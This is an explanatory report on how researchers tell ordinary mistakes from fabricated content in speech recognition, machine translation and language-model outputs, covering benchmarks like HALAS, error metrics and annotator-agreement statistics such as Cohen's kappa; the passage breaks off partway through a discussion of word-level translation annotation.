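# Where ordinary error ends and fabrication begins in the outputs of generative models

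## What it means to separate errors from fabrications

Generative models are programs that learn from many examples to produce new material, such as a transcript, a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Many researchers consider some of the models' mistakes a separate kind of failure, in which the model makes content up instead of getting something wrong. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", but fields and authors differ over what the word covers. *Fabrication* can serve as a neutral term for whatever a given field sets apart as made-up content.

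Suppose a doctor dictates "fifteen milligrams". One speech recognition system writes "fifty milligrams" and another writes "thank you for watching". Both are wrong, but only the second seems made up. The second failure is also realistic. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper on recordings without speech, and phrases like "thank you for watching" were among its most common outputs. They treat a mishearing, such as "this guy" for "the sky", as a phonetic error rather than a hallucination.

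A better first test than severity is whether the mistake has a traceable origin, either in the input or in something the model has learned. Severity fails as a test because the wrong dose, an ordinary error, could injure a patient, while anyone reading the notes would spot the fabricated video sign-off at once. The wrong dose can be traced to the recording, since "fifty" sounds like "fifteen", but nothing in the recording sounds like "thank you for watching". However, that phrase has an origin too, as Barański and colleagues point to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The intuition that the two mistakes differ in kind is therefore strong, but the rule behind it is not yet clear.

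### Four tasks and their standards

Researchers have drawn the line in four main settings, and in each they check the output against something different.

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, so the text should be judged against the recording. In practice, researchers usually compare it with a human-made reference transcript and count the wrong words to get a word error rate. Recordings without speech make a cleaner test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript for these recordings is empty, so any text is invented.

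A machine translation is judged by whether it preserves the meaning of the source sentence. Good translators add, drop and reorder words, so the lack of a word-for-word match is weak evidence of error or fabrication. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the translation literature reserves "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from the source.

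In summarization, the source document is the only authority. In one example from Ji and colleagues' survey, a news report mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary states that China has begun them. The document neither supports nor contradicts this claim. The field calls such content extrinsic, and content that contradicts the document intrinsic. The claim may well be true, but it still counts as a hallucination under the survey's definition.

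The fourth setting is question answering by large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Users often supply no document, and the standard is then facts about the world. LLMs also translate and summarize, so the standard depends on the task rather than the program.

Where the line between error and fabrication falls depends partly on what an output is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine giving a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies open questions could call it correct. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition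 of hallucination makes three choices, often without stating them: what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Invention is also easier to detect when the standard is a recording than when it is facts about the world. If a recording is silent, the correct output is nothing, so anything the model produces is invented. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is a question that has no answer, but most questions have one. When an LLM gives a wrong date, for example, a checker can't tell from the answer alone whether the date was invented or misremembered. This is a large part of why LLM researchers have looked for criteria other than a missing counterpart.

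### Text written one token at a time

Whisper, modern translation systems and LLMs all write text in the same basic way, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already written. With x for the source and yₜ for the token at step t, this is

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

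The program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker.

A model's choice of the next word can depend mostly on its input or mostly on the words that come before. In text taken from online videos, "watching" is likely to follow "thank you for", whatever the recording being transcribed contains. A model that has learned such patterns can produce fluent text with almost no influence from the source, so fluency is not evidence that the model has used its input.

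Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to measure how much each token in a translation depends on the source text and how much on the tokens already written. Their method works backwards through the network from a chosen token and divides the credit for it between the two, so that the shares add up to 1. In a system trained on English and French, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. They then forced the system to start from the opening of an unrelated sentence, and the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when that opening was a single token.

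That was a small system by present standards, but *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that in LLMs, too, the text already written gains influence as it gets longer. A forced opening is an artificial way to make a system fail, though, and *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) did not find the same loss of source influence in hallucinations that the model produced on its own. Token-by-token generation explains how a model can produce text detached from its source, but it doesn't establish that fading source influence is the usual cause.

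An LLM answering from memory is a slightly different case because its only input is the question, with no recording or document to draw on. Any facts have to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Even when the weights hold nothing useful about the question, the model can still compute a probability for every possible next token, so it will produce an answer unless "I don't know" is a likely continuation.

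### Five candidate criteria

Researchers have used at least five criteria to separate fabrications from ordinary errors:

- No counterpart: nothing in the source corresponds to the output, or to some part of it, a property known as detachment.
- No support: the source gives no grounds for the content, even if the content is on the right subject and happens to be true.
- No knowledge: the model lacks the fact that the question asks for, or cannot retrieve it, and produces an answer anyway.
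- Unwarranted confidence: the output presents something false as fact, with no sign of doubt.
- Greater severity: a fabrication is an error that distorts or harms more than others do, so that the difference is one of degree.

These criteria do not pick out the same outputs. The summary about China has a counterpart in its document, which does mention clinical trials, but the document does not support it. With LLMs, the sharpest conflict is between the knowledge and confidence criteria. A model with no information about when a minor novelist was born might answer, "I'm not sure, but possibly 1871." This is a fabrication by the knowledge criterion, since the model had no basis for the year, but not by the confidence criterion, since the answer is hedged. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, hold that a suitably hedged error is a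 hypothesis for the reader to consider, and they reserve "hallucination" for errors delivered without qualification. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, similarly has its annotators label an unsupported claim as a hallucination if it is stated as fact, and a wrong answer as only an error if it admits uncertainty.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use both criteria. They call an error a hallucination only if the model was confident, and then ask whether it could have answered correctly. Since nobody can directly inspect a model's knowledge, they count knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer after some rewording of the question or some change of instructions or sampling settings. They also audited text-based papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined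 it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, but it suggests that the confusion comes more from researchers' practice than from disagreement about the distinction.

Some authors rely on examples more than on a single criterion. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) contrasts a mistake, such as typing "pritn" for "print", with a hallucination, such as confidently calling a function named "calculateSquareRoot" that the library does not contain. The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because the invented name follows the naming habits of real programmers, which the model has learned, and so has an origin much as the misspelling does.

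Other papers do not separate errors from fabrications. *HAD* (2025), which sorts outputs into eleven categories, applies "hallucination" to anything that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to its context, so the term covers both a wrong date and an invented person. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how people react to false answers, prepared genuine answers alongside "minor" and "major" hallucinations, distinguishing the false answers by severity.

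### How researchers measure agreement between judges

The distinction is useful in research only if different people apply it in the same way. To test this, researchers have several people independently label the same outputs according to written guidelines. Raw agreement, the share of outputs that get the same label from everyone, is a poor measure of consistency because two annotators who label at random will also agree some of the time.

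Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Aₒ is the observed agreement between two annotators and Aₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement did exceed it. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The estimate of chance agreement assumes that each annotator uses each label, such as "fabrication", as often as she actually did, but assigns the labels without looking at the outputs.

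Suppose two annotators label 100 outputs as follows.

| | B: fabrication | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fabrication | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: not | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 outputs, 8 that both label "fabrication" and 84 that neither does, so raw agreement is 0.92. Each rater uses the label for 12% of the outputs. By chance, both would use it for 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144 of the outputs and neither would for 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, which makes chance agreement 0.789. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.62.

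The gap between 0.92 and 0.62 arises because fabrications are rare, so most of the raw agreement concerns outputs that nobody would have suspected. If each annotator marked four fabrications and they never marked the same one, they would still agree on the other 92 outputs. Raw agreement would again be 0.92, but kappa would be about −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of items placed there by one annotator that the other also places there. In the table, this share is 8 out of 12.

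The same property makes kappa hard to compare between studies. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged whether dogs had an eye condition severe enough to rule out breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they agreed on just one severe case. When the researchers rearranged the figures so that the two categories were about equally common, the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. Critics blame the measure for such results. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the complaint that kappa is calculated as if annotators always guessed, and so tends to underestimate agreement on rare categories. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, arguing that reliability means being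 able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is rare, agreement on the rare cases is the real test. Their defence is the stronger argument for fabrication, because the purpose of the annotation is to identify the rare cases.

Two related measures cover more complicated designs. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more annotators by counting the pairs who agree. If two out of three choose "fabrication", one of the three possible pairs agrees. The measure estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works even when some labels are missing, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. This matters for graded labels, where "minor" against "major" is a smaller disagreement than "no error" against "major". All three measures are 0.62 for the table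 above.

There is no settled answer to whether 0.62 is good enough, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". On one widely used scale, 0.62 counts as "substantial" agreement. Klaus Krippendorff's stricter convention requires 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions, so the imaginary annotators would fall short of both.

### Two readings of the distinction

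There are two ways to understand the contrast between "fifty milligrams" and "thank you for watching". The first is that the model produces them differently. The sound guides the choice of words in "fifty milligrams" but hardly matters in "thank you for watching". If so, the difference should be detectable inside the model without anyone judging the output, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations. One might also expect a remedy for one kind of failure to do little for the other.

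On the second reading, the model always computes likely next tokens, and errors differ from fabrications only in how people judge them. People call an output made up when they can't reconstruct where it came from, or when it is wrong enough to startle them. An engineer who knows that Whisper learned from video transcripts may find the sign-off as easy to explain as the misheard dose. If this reading is right, people's judgments should vary with what they know and how bad the mistake seems.

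Agreement among annotators cannot by itself show whether errors and fabrications differ inside the model. Annotators might agree closely because they share a prejudice, a possibility Artstein and Poesio raise about coding schemes in general. They might also disagree about a real difference if it leaves too little trace in the text they read.

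## Speech recognition: words with no counterpart in the sound

Speech recognition is the most promising field for separating errors from fabrications because anyone can play the recording and compare it with the transcript. The obvious rule is to count a wrong word as misheard if it resembles what the speaker said and as invented if it doesn't. A listener can apply this rule without judging whether the transcript is true, how much harm it could do or what information the model contains.

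Most ordinary errors fit the rule. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran five-minute recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester through CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper that its developers present as less prone to hallucination. When the system substituted one word or phrase for another, the substitute sounded at least partly like the original 68.5% of the time. For example, it transcribed "Gurmukhi", the name of a Punjabi script, as "good monkey". The sound of the original explains that mistake, and training on more speech of this kind would probably make such mistakes less common. It is much less clear why such training would stop a system from writing "thank you for watching" when the recording is silent.

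### Word error rate

The usual score for transcripts takes no account of resemblance. To compute word error rate, software lines up the transcript with the reference text and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference text,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

A mishearing and an invention can have the same word error rate. In an example from Frieske and Shi's *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), the reference text reads "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" and the system outputs "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch". The output has two substitutions ("miller" and "fifths") and two insertions ("made" and "her"), so the rate is 4/8, or 50%. Suppose a second system gets all eight words right but then adds "thank you for watching". Those four insertions also give a rate of 50%.

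The formula can also count a single mishearing as several errors. CrisperWhisper wrote "some of us" for "summer's", which counts as three errors, although Harrington and colleagues treat it as one because the three words are a single interpretation of the same sounds. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

### A first definition and a three-part test

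Frieske and Shi were, to their knowledge, the first to study hallucination as a distinct type of speech recognition error. Earlier researchers had used the word for deliberately generating errors. Frieske and Shi define a hallucination as a fluent and coherent transcript that is unrelated in meaning to the utterance. In their example, the speaker reads "Captain Lake did not look at all like a London dandy now", and the system produces a passage that begins "will you let annabel ask her" and later mentions an Aunt Rachel.

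Their test labels an output a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

- Its word error rate is above 30%.
- Its cosine similarity to the reference text is below 0.2.
- Its perplexity is below 200.

Cosine similarity compares two texts as vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. If o is the vector for the output and r the vector for the reference text, the similarity is o·r / (‖o‖ ‖r‖), which is close to 1 for texts with similar content and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexity measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model, in this case Google's small Flan-T5. If the model assigns probability P to a sentence of n words, the sentence's perplexity is (1/P)^(1/n), so incoherent text scores higher than ordinary prose.

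The first condition picks out bad transcripts, the second removes mishearings that keep part of the meaning, and the third removes gibberish. None of these conditions uses the recording, so the test relies on unrelated meaning as a sign of unrelated sound. It also judges each utterance as a whole, so it would probably miss the "thank you for watching" that followed the correct sentence about millimeters. Frieske and Shi chose the thresholds based on how errors clustered in their own data. When other researchers later applied the same thresholds to other systems, the results rarely matched the judgments of human annotators.

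Their experiments support the distinction better than the test does. They trained a recognizer on about 360 hours of audiobooks, then trained four more versions with about 8% more data, in which the recordings were paired with the wrong text. The versions differed in whether the recordings or the texts repeated.

| Mismatched data | Average word error rate | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | Few hallucinations |
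| Different recordings, different texts | 13.9% | More hallucinations when noise comes before the speech |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated | 15.4% | More repetition of words and phrases |
| Repeated recordings, different texts | 12.2% | No marked effect |
| Different recordings, repeated texts | 27.4% | Copies of the repeated texts |

The second row is the most informative. When Frieske and Shi put a burst of random noise at the start of the test recordings, this version hallucinated more, but its phonetic errors stayed about the same. Noise throughout the recording added phonetic errors but not hallucinations. The two respond to different causes, which is a good reason to think they are different kinds of mistake. Memorization doesn't explain most of this version's hallucinations, because they weren't copies of training texts.

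However, the three-part test sorted the outputs, so the separation depends partly on its thresholds. Hallucinations were only 1–2% of outputs for most versions, and the patterns became clear only when Frieske and Shi doubled the mismatched data. The added noise also did not cause hallucinations on a crowdsourced collection whose recordings were already noisy.

### Sound or meaning

Two later definitions separate what Frieske and Shi had combined. One comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which annotators marked hallucinations by hand. They compared the transcript with the recording, ignoring the reference text, and marked any part with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". An "okay" that nobody said counts as a hallucination, even if it makes no difference to the meaning.

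In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition of hallucination. They gave the reference text and the transcript to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to choose between "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" and "no error". Their instructions count both invented content and "significant changes in the meaning from the ground truth" as hallucination. Their hallucination error rate is the share of outputs labelled "hallucination error".

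The hallucination error rate can rank systems differently from word error rate. On mock medical consultations, the recognizer wav2vec2 had a word error rate of 47.9% and a hallucination error rate of 13.7%. Qwen2-Audio, which builds speech recognition on a language model, had a much lower word error rate (25.5%) but a higher hallucination error rate (22.8%). Word error rate can also count harmless differences as errors. In an air traffic recording, Whisper transcribed "lufthansa four three nine three" as "Lufthansa 4393", and the utterance got a word error rate of 75% although GPT-4o mini found no error.

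The two definitions disagree most plainly when a small change of sound reverses the meaning. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, report a system that transcribed "I can not rotate my neck" as "I can rotate my neck". The HALAS annotators would have had nothing to mark, since every word in the transcript was spoken. Under Atwany and colleagues' instructions, the contradiction could make it a hallucination. Those instructions also conflict with each other when the dictated dose of "fifteen milligrams" is transcribed as "fifty", because they exclude phonetic errors from hallucination but include significant changes of meaning.

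Some disagreements are harder to settle. Atwany and colleagues' human annotators called both of these outputs hallucinations:

- A speaker in a medical recording said "probably i i had asthma", and the system wrote "What about Erasmus?"
- A speaker in a legal recording said "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", and the system wrote "How much is the tail?"

Both transcripts change the meaning completely, so they fit Atwany and colleagues' definition, but it is less certain that they fit the HALAS definition. Neither paper makes this comparison, so the analysis that follows is this report's own, based on ordinary pronunciation rather than on the recordings.

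"Asthma" sounds much like the end of "Erasmus", so "Erasmus" is a plausible mishearing. "What about" has much less in common with "probably I had". An annotator marking individual words might therefore call the first half of the transcript invented and the second half misheard. In the legal example, "the tail" resembles "Patel" because both have a weak syllable followed by a stressed one that runs from t to l. But the resemblance might well be a coincidence, since "Patel" comes at the start of the utterance and "the tail" at the end of the transcript, and nothing in the page numbers sounds like "How much is".

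Resemblance comes in degrees, and two short phrases will often share a few sounds by chance. A rule that requires *no* correspondence therefore doesn't tell annotators how much resemblance is enough to count. Applied strictly, the rule also covers errors that few people would call made up. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, 31.5% of substitutions had little or no phonetic similarity to the original. One was "several" for "disabled", and others came from the system correcting grammar or a stumble. Yet the researchers found only one error that looked like a hallucination, because they reserve the word for longer stretches of unrelated text. Their definition adds length to phonetic similarity as a criterion.

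Even a close resemblance doesn't prove that the sound determined the word. The benchmark *MondegreensEval* uses synthetic speech with added noise to test models on 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical but differ in meaning. In the worst case, a medium-sized Whisper model wrote the wrong phrase 20.5% of the time. *MondegreensEval* attributes such errors to the model's expectations about language overriding weak evidence from the audio, but distinguishes them from hallucination. They are mishearings if the test is resemblance to the sound, though many people have the influence of learned text in mind when they call an output invented.

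### What seven systems invented

HALAS shows what the sound-based rule picks out in real speech. Barański and colleagues started with 119 hours of company earnings calls by speakers from 27 countries, divided into 57,390 short recordings. They ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognizers on every recording.

To find difficult audio, they compared the transcripts of each recording in pairs, treating one system's transcript as the reference text for the other's, and averaged the word error rates. If seven good systems produce seven different transcripts, the recording is probably hard to understand. They took the recordings with the highest averages and asked annotators to discard any that had no speech, had several people talking at once, or were mostly in another language. Two annotators independently marked the transcripts of each remaining recording, and a third settled disagreements.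 The finished dataset has 3,611 recordings.

| System | Transcripts with a hallucination | Hallucinations from its ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 48% |
| Whisper large v3 | 23.8% | 59% |
| Whisper large v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 44% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 83% |
| Whisper large v2 | 43.8% | 53% |

These rates apply only to audio that the researchers selected for its difficulty, so we can infer little from them about how often the systems hallucinate in normal use. Many of the recordings are also extremely short. A fraction of a second hardly leaves time for one syllable, and it must sometimes be hard to tell whether the transcript "you" matches the sound. When Barański and colleagues set aside a test portion with at least one second of audio and three words per recording, the average rate was 22.6% in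 that portion and 33.6% in the rest.

The result in the right-hand column is more striking. On average, 55% of the marked hallucinations came from a system's ten most common phrases, and 75% from its thirty most common. Thirteen items appeared on all seven systems' lists, including "okay", "thank you", "yeah" and "question". This supports the idea of a separate kind of failure, since the systems seem to reuse a stock of phrases regardless of what the speaker said. The typical invention is therefore a word or two of filler, unlike the Annabel passage.

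It also counts against the three-part test. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, far below Frieske and Shi's threshold of 30%. Barański and colleagues also measured how well perplexity separates transcripts with hallucinations from those without. It scored at most 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because a correct transcript and an invented "thank you" are both fluent.

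The sound-based rule works only if people can hear what the speaker said, and sometimes they can't. The annotator who settled disagreements in HALAS marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, found 69 passages that they could not reliably make out, and CrisperWhisper produced text for 57 of them. Nobody can tell whether those 57 transcriptions are good guesses, mishearings or inventions.

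### Loops

Recognizers sometimes repeat a word or phrase over and over. Researchers call this looping or oscillation, and they disagree about whether it counts as hallucination.

Frieske and Shi treat repetitive output as a separate category. In their example, the speaker says "indeed ah" and the system writes "a ay indeed ay ay ay" and carries on. Such outputs often contain much of the correct transcript, so they stay similar to the reference text however long they get. Atwany and colleagues list repetitive nonsense among the non-hallucination errors, but their human annotators labeled one repetitive transcript a hallucination. It replaced a sentence about a musician leaving a band with "The first is the oldest, which is also the oldest" and then kept repeating "the oldest".

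HALAS labels a repeated word "looping" if the speaker said it and "looping hallucination" if nobody did. The distinction is sensible but doesn't settle whether all looping is ordinary error. If a speaker says "margin" once and the transcript has it twenty times, the word has a counterpart in the recording, but nineteen of its occurrences do not. This is an ordinary error if the test is whether a word resembles something in the recording, but most of it is invented if each piece of text must correspond to its own piece of sound. The choice of test matters little for the HALAS totals, as only 1.1% of transcripts contained loops on average, though the figure for Canary-1B-Flash was 3.1%.

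### Scores that need no listener

Listening to recordings is slow, so some researchers have looked for a signature of hallucination in the reference text and transcript alone. Ramirez, Chkhetiani and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR*, count errors that occur in a row. In their account, a system hallucinates when it keeps producing words that have no basis in the audio, or when it skips long stretches of speech. They define three rates, each a number of runs per hour of audio:

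- The fabrication rate counts runs of N or more inserted or substituted words.
- The omission rate counts runs of N or more deleted words.
- The hallucination rate counts runs of N or more errors of any type.

They set N at 5 and tested three systems on 146 hours of English. Universal-1, which their company AssemblyAI developed, had a fabrication rate 41% lower than Whisper large v3's and a hallucination rate 30% lower.

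The rule is easy to apply and reproduce, but the number of wrong words is a poor guide to whether they resemble the audio. One of the speakers in Harrington and colleagues' study said "he's getting towards his thirties", which was transcribed as "it's going to all just us that". All seven words are wrong, so the rule would count a fabrication, even though the start of the transcript sounds like a garbled version of the speech. The rule would miss an invented "thank you for watching", which has only four words, and most of the stock phrases in HALAS. The overall rate also includes omissions, so leaving out five words in a row counts as a hallucination even if the system writes nothing in their place.

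SHALLOW, a benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, gives each transcript four scores and deliberately does not combine them. The *lexical* score is a weighted sum, 0.5rᵢ + 0.3rₛ + 0.2r_d, of the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words. Insertions get the largest weight because they usually have the least basis in the audio. The *phonetic* score measures how different the transcript and the reference text would sound, the *morphological* score covers grammar and sentence structure, and the *semantic* score measures the change in meaning.

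The terminology is confusing. Koudounas and colleagues define hallucinations as fluent transcripts completely unrelated to the audio, but they use "phonetic fabrications" for wrong words that sound similar to the right ones, the kind of error other researchers contrast with hallucinations. Their formula gives a higher score the more the sounds differ, which is the opposite of what the name implies. In one of their constructed examples, "I bent to the retirement party" for "I went to the retirement party" gets 0.04. Adding "with magical stones" to a sentence about playing chess gets 0.31. A low score therefore suggests a mishearing, and a high one something closer to an invention.

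The benchmark shows differences that word error rate misses. Averaged over the test collections, Whisper large v3 and Canary had almost the same word error rate, 14.2% and 14.3%, but Whisper's lexical score was worse (6.7 against 5.4 on a scale of 100) and its semantic score slightly better. Across the twelve systems tested, the four scores rose and fell together when transcripts were fairly accurate. In very bad transcripts, where inventions are most likely, the scores were less closely related and some pairs even moved in opposite directions, so a single score is least informative there.

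Even with separate scores for an error, someone still has to decide which score defines a hallucination. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) treats a large divergence in meaning from the reference text as a defining property of hallucinations, and measures it with SHALLOW's semantic score. The transcript in which the patient can rotate his neck gets about 61 out of 100 on that score because of one missing word.

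### Recordings without speech

Many of these difficulties disappear when nobody is speaking, because researchers can then count any text as invented without judging resemblance, meaning or length.

Measured this way, the rates can be very high. Ramirez and colleagues took 400 clips of background noise from two collections, leaving out categories that might contain human voices. Whisper large v3 and Canary-1B produced text for nearly every clip, while Universal-1 did so for about 10%. Canary's text was mostly short words such as "and", whereas Whisper sometimes produced long, plausible sentences. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports lower rates for Whisper large v3 with its built-in non-speech filter switched on: 44% on environmental sounds, 76% on city noises and 21% on a broader collection. The spread suggests that the rate depends heavily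 on the choice of clips and settings, so none of these figures can serve as a system's overall hallucination rate.

Results on noise may also not carry over to speech, which is why Barański and colleagues built HALAS from real conversations. The rule also does not fit every case neatly. Whisper's outputs on non-speech audio include applause markers and imitations of animal noises. If a dog barks and the transcript reads "woof", the word counts as invented under the rule because nobody spoke, but it resembles the recorded sound at least as closely as "Erasmus" resembles "asthma".

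## Translation: text detached from the source sentence

Because a translation doesn't sound like its source, annotators have to compare meanings. The usual view in this field is that a mistranslation is, figuratively, a failed attempt to render something in the source, while a hallucination is no attempt at all. In practice, "attempt" means that a reader can match the wrong words to some part of the source. If a German sentence mentions Hamburg and the English version has Hanover instead, the system has mistranslated the name. If the English version is about a hotel breakfast, and nothing in the German could have been mistranslated that way, it is a hallucination.

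### Early definitions

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers usually cite this work under Katherine Lee, another of its authors.) They provoked such translations by slightly changing the source sentence. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the test, which relies on BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, scored here from 0 to 1.

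1. Translate a sentence, and continue only if the result is reasonably close to the reference translation (BLEU above 0.09).
2. Put a common word at the start of the source sentence and translate it again.
3. Count a hallucination if the new translation has almost nothing in common with the old one (BLEU below 0.01).

This test only detects instability, because it compares two translations without checking the second against the source. But such a collapse is hard to explain as ordinary mistranslation when the system has just translated nearly the same sentence acceptably.

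The collapses mostly affected sentences that the system had memorized. Raunak and colleagues trained ten small systems on different random parts of a German-English collection, then measured how much the translation of each sentence depended on having that sentence in the training data. Adding a word produced a hallucination in 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, compared with one of 100 other sentences chosen at random. The counts were 8 and 4 when they used a cruder measure of memorization, exact matches with the reference translation.

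They also described "natural" hallucinations, which occur without tampering, and divided them into two types. A *detached* hallucination is fluent but conveys none of the source's meaning. In their example, a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls became a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An *oscillatory* hallucination fails to convey the source's meaning and repeats itself. A sentence about a company that made 30 million pizzas became one about the United States that kept repeating "has been in".

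### Detachment as the dividing line

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) contains the most influential version of the distinction. Professional translators first decided whether each machine translation from German into English was correct. If it wasn't, they answered yes-or-no questions about three kinds of hallucination.

| Kind | What the German sentence means | What the system wrote | Number found |
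|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
| Strongly detached | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground tickets are too expensive | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." | 90 |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |

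The translators also flagged two kinds of ordinary error: omissions, where part of the source is missing from the translation, and mistranslated names or dates. A third group covers everything else, such as faulty word order.

The strongly detached category was new. Guerreiro and colleagues found many fluent hallucinations that keep a fragment of the source, as the hotel sentence keeps Stockholm. Earlier researchers had assumed that fluent hallucinations have no relation to the source.

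A wrong name can do far more damage than a stray remark about a hotel, and they accept that it is a critical error in a system that people use. They still do not class it as a hallucination, because it is "an incorrect attempt to translate part of" the source. They define hallucination by how the output relates to the source, not by how much harm it does. The Stockholm sentence has the right name, but it is a hallucination because the rest is unrelated to ticket prices.

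The line is harder to draw in another of their strongly detached examples. The German "Ich freue mich über jeden Tag, wo es mir so gut geht!" means roughly "I'm glad of every day that I feel this well!" The system translated this as "I look forward to seeing you every day!" "Every day" is in the German, and "ich freue mich" means "I look forward" when followed by the preposition "auf" instead of "über". Much of the sentence therefore looks like a misreading, and only "seeing you" has no apparent source. A single label for the whole sentence can't record that mixture, which may be one reason the translators agreed much less often on strong detachment than on full detachment.

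### What the annotated sample contains

Of the 3,415 outputs the translators labeled, 2,048 (60%) were correct, 1,073 (31%) had translation errors but no hallucination, and 294 (9%) were hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues chose the sample to contain bad outputs, so these percentages don't estimate how often the system failed. They had the system translate about 1.3 million sentences and scored the results with several automatic methods for finding hallucinations. For each method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4%. Earlier studies of text similar to the training data had reported hallucination rates between 0.2% and 2%, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected their system's rate to be near the bottom of that range.

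The 118 fully detached outputs contain only 44 different texts. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" also appeared as the translation of a sentence about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming. Speech recognizers similarly produce stock phrases regardless of what the speaker said. Only 4 of the 44 texts were exact copies of translations in the training data, but the others contained long passages that occur often in that data. So these outputs come from what the system learned rather than from the sentence it was translating.

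The labels describe only what professional translators could see in the text. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the system had ignored the source when it produced a detached sentence.

### Three questions for a wrong word

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to single words. They used the smallest version of NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model from Meta, and covered 18 translation directions, including German-English and Spanish-Yoruba. For each direction they kept 144 to 197 translations, some chosen at random and others because automatic scores suggested a problem.

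Their guidelines define a hallucination as containing "information completely unrelated to the input". To decide whether a wrong word is hallucinated or just mistranslated, the annotator compares it with the source word that might lie behind it and asks three questions:

- Do the two words belong to the same general category of meaning?
- Do they have a semantic connection?
- Can the annotator come up with a "reasonable theory" of how they are associated?

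The word is hallucinated only if the answer to all three is no.

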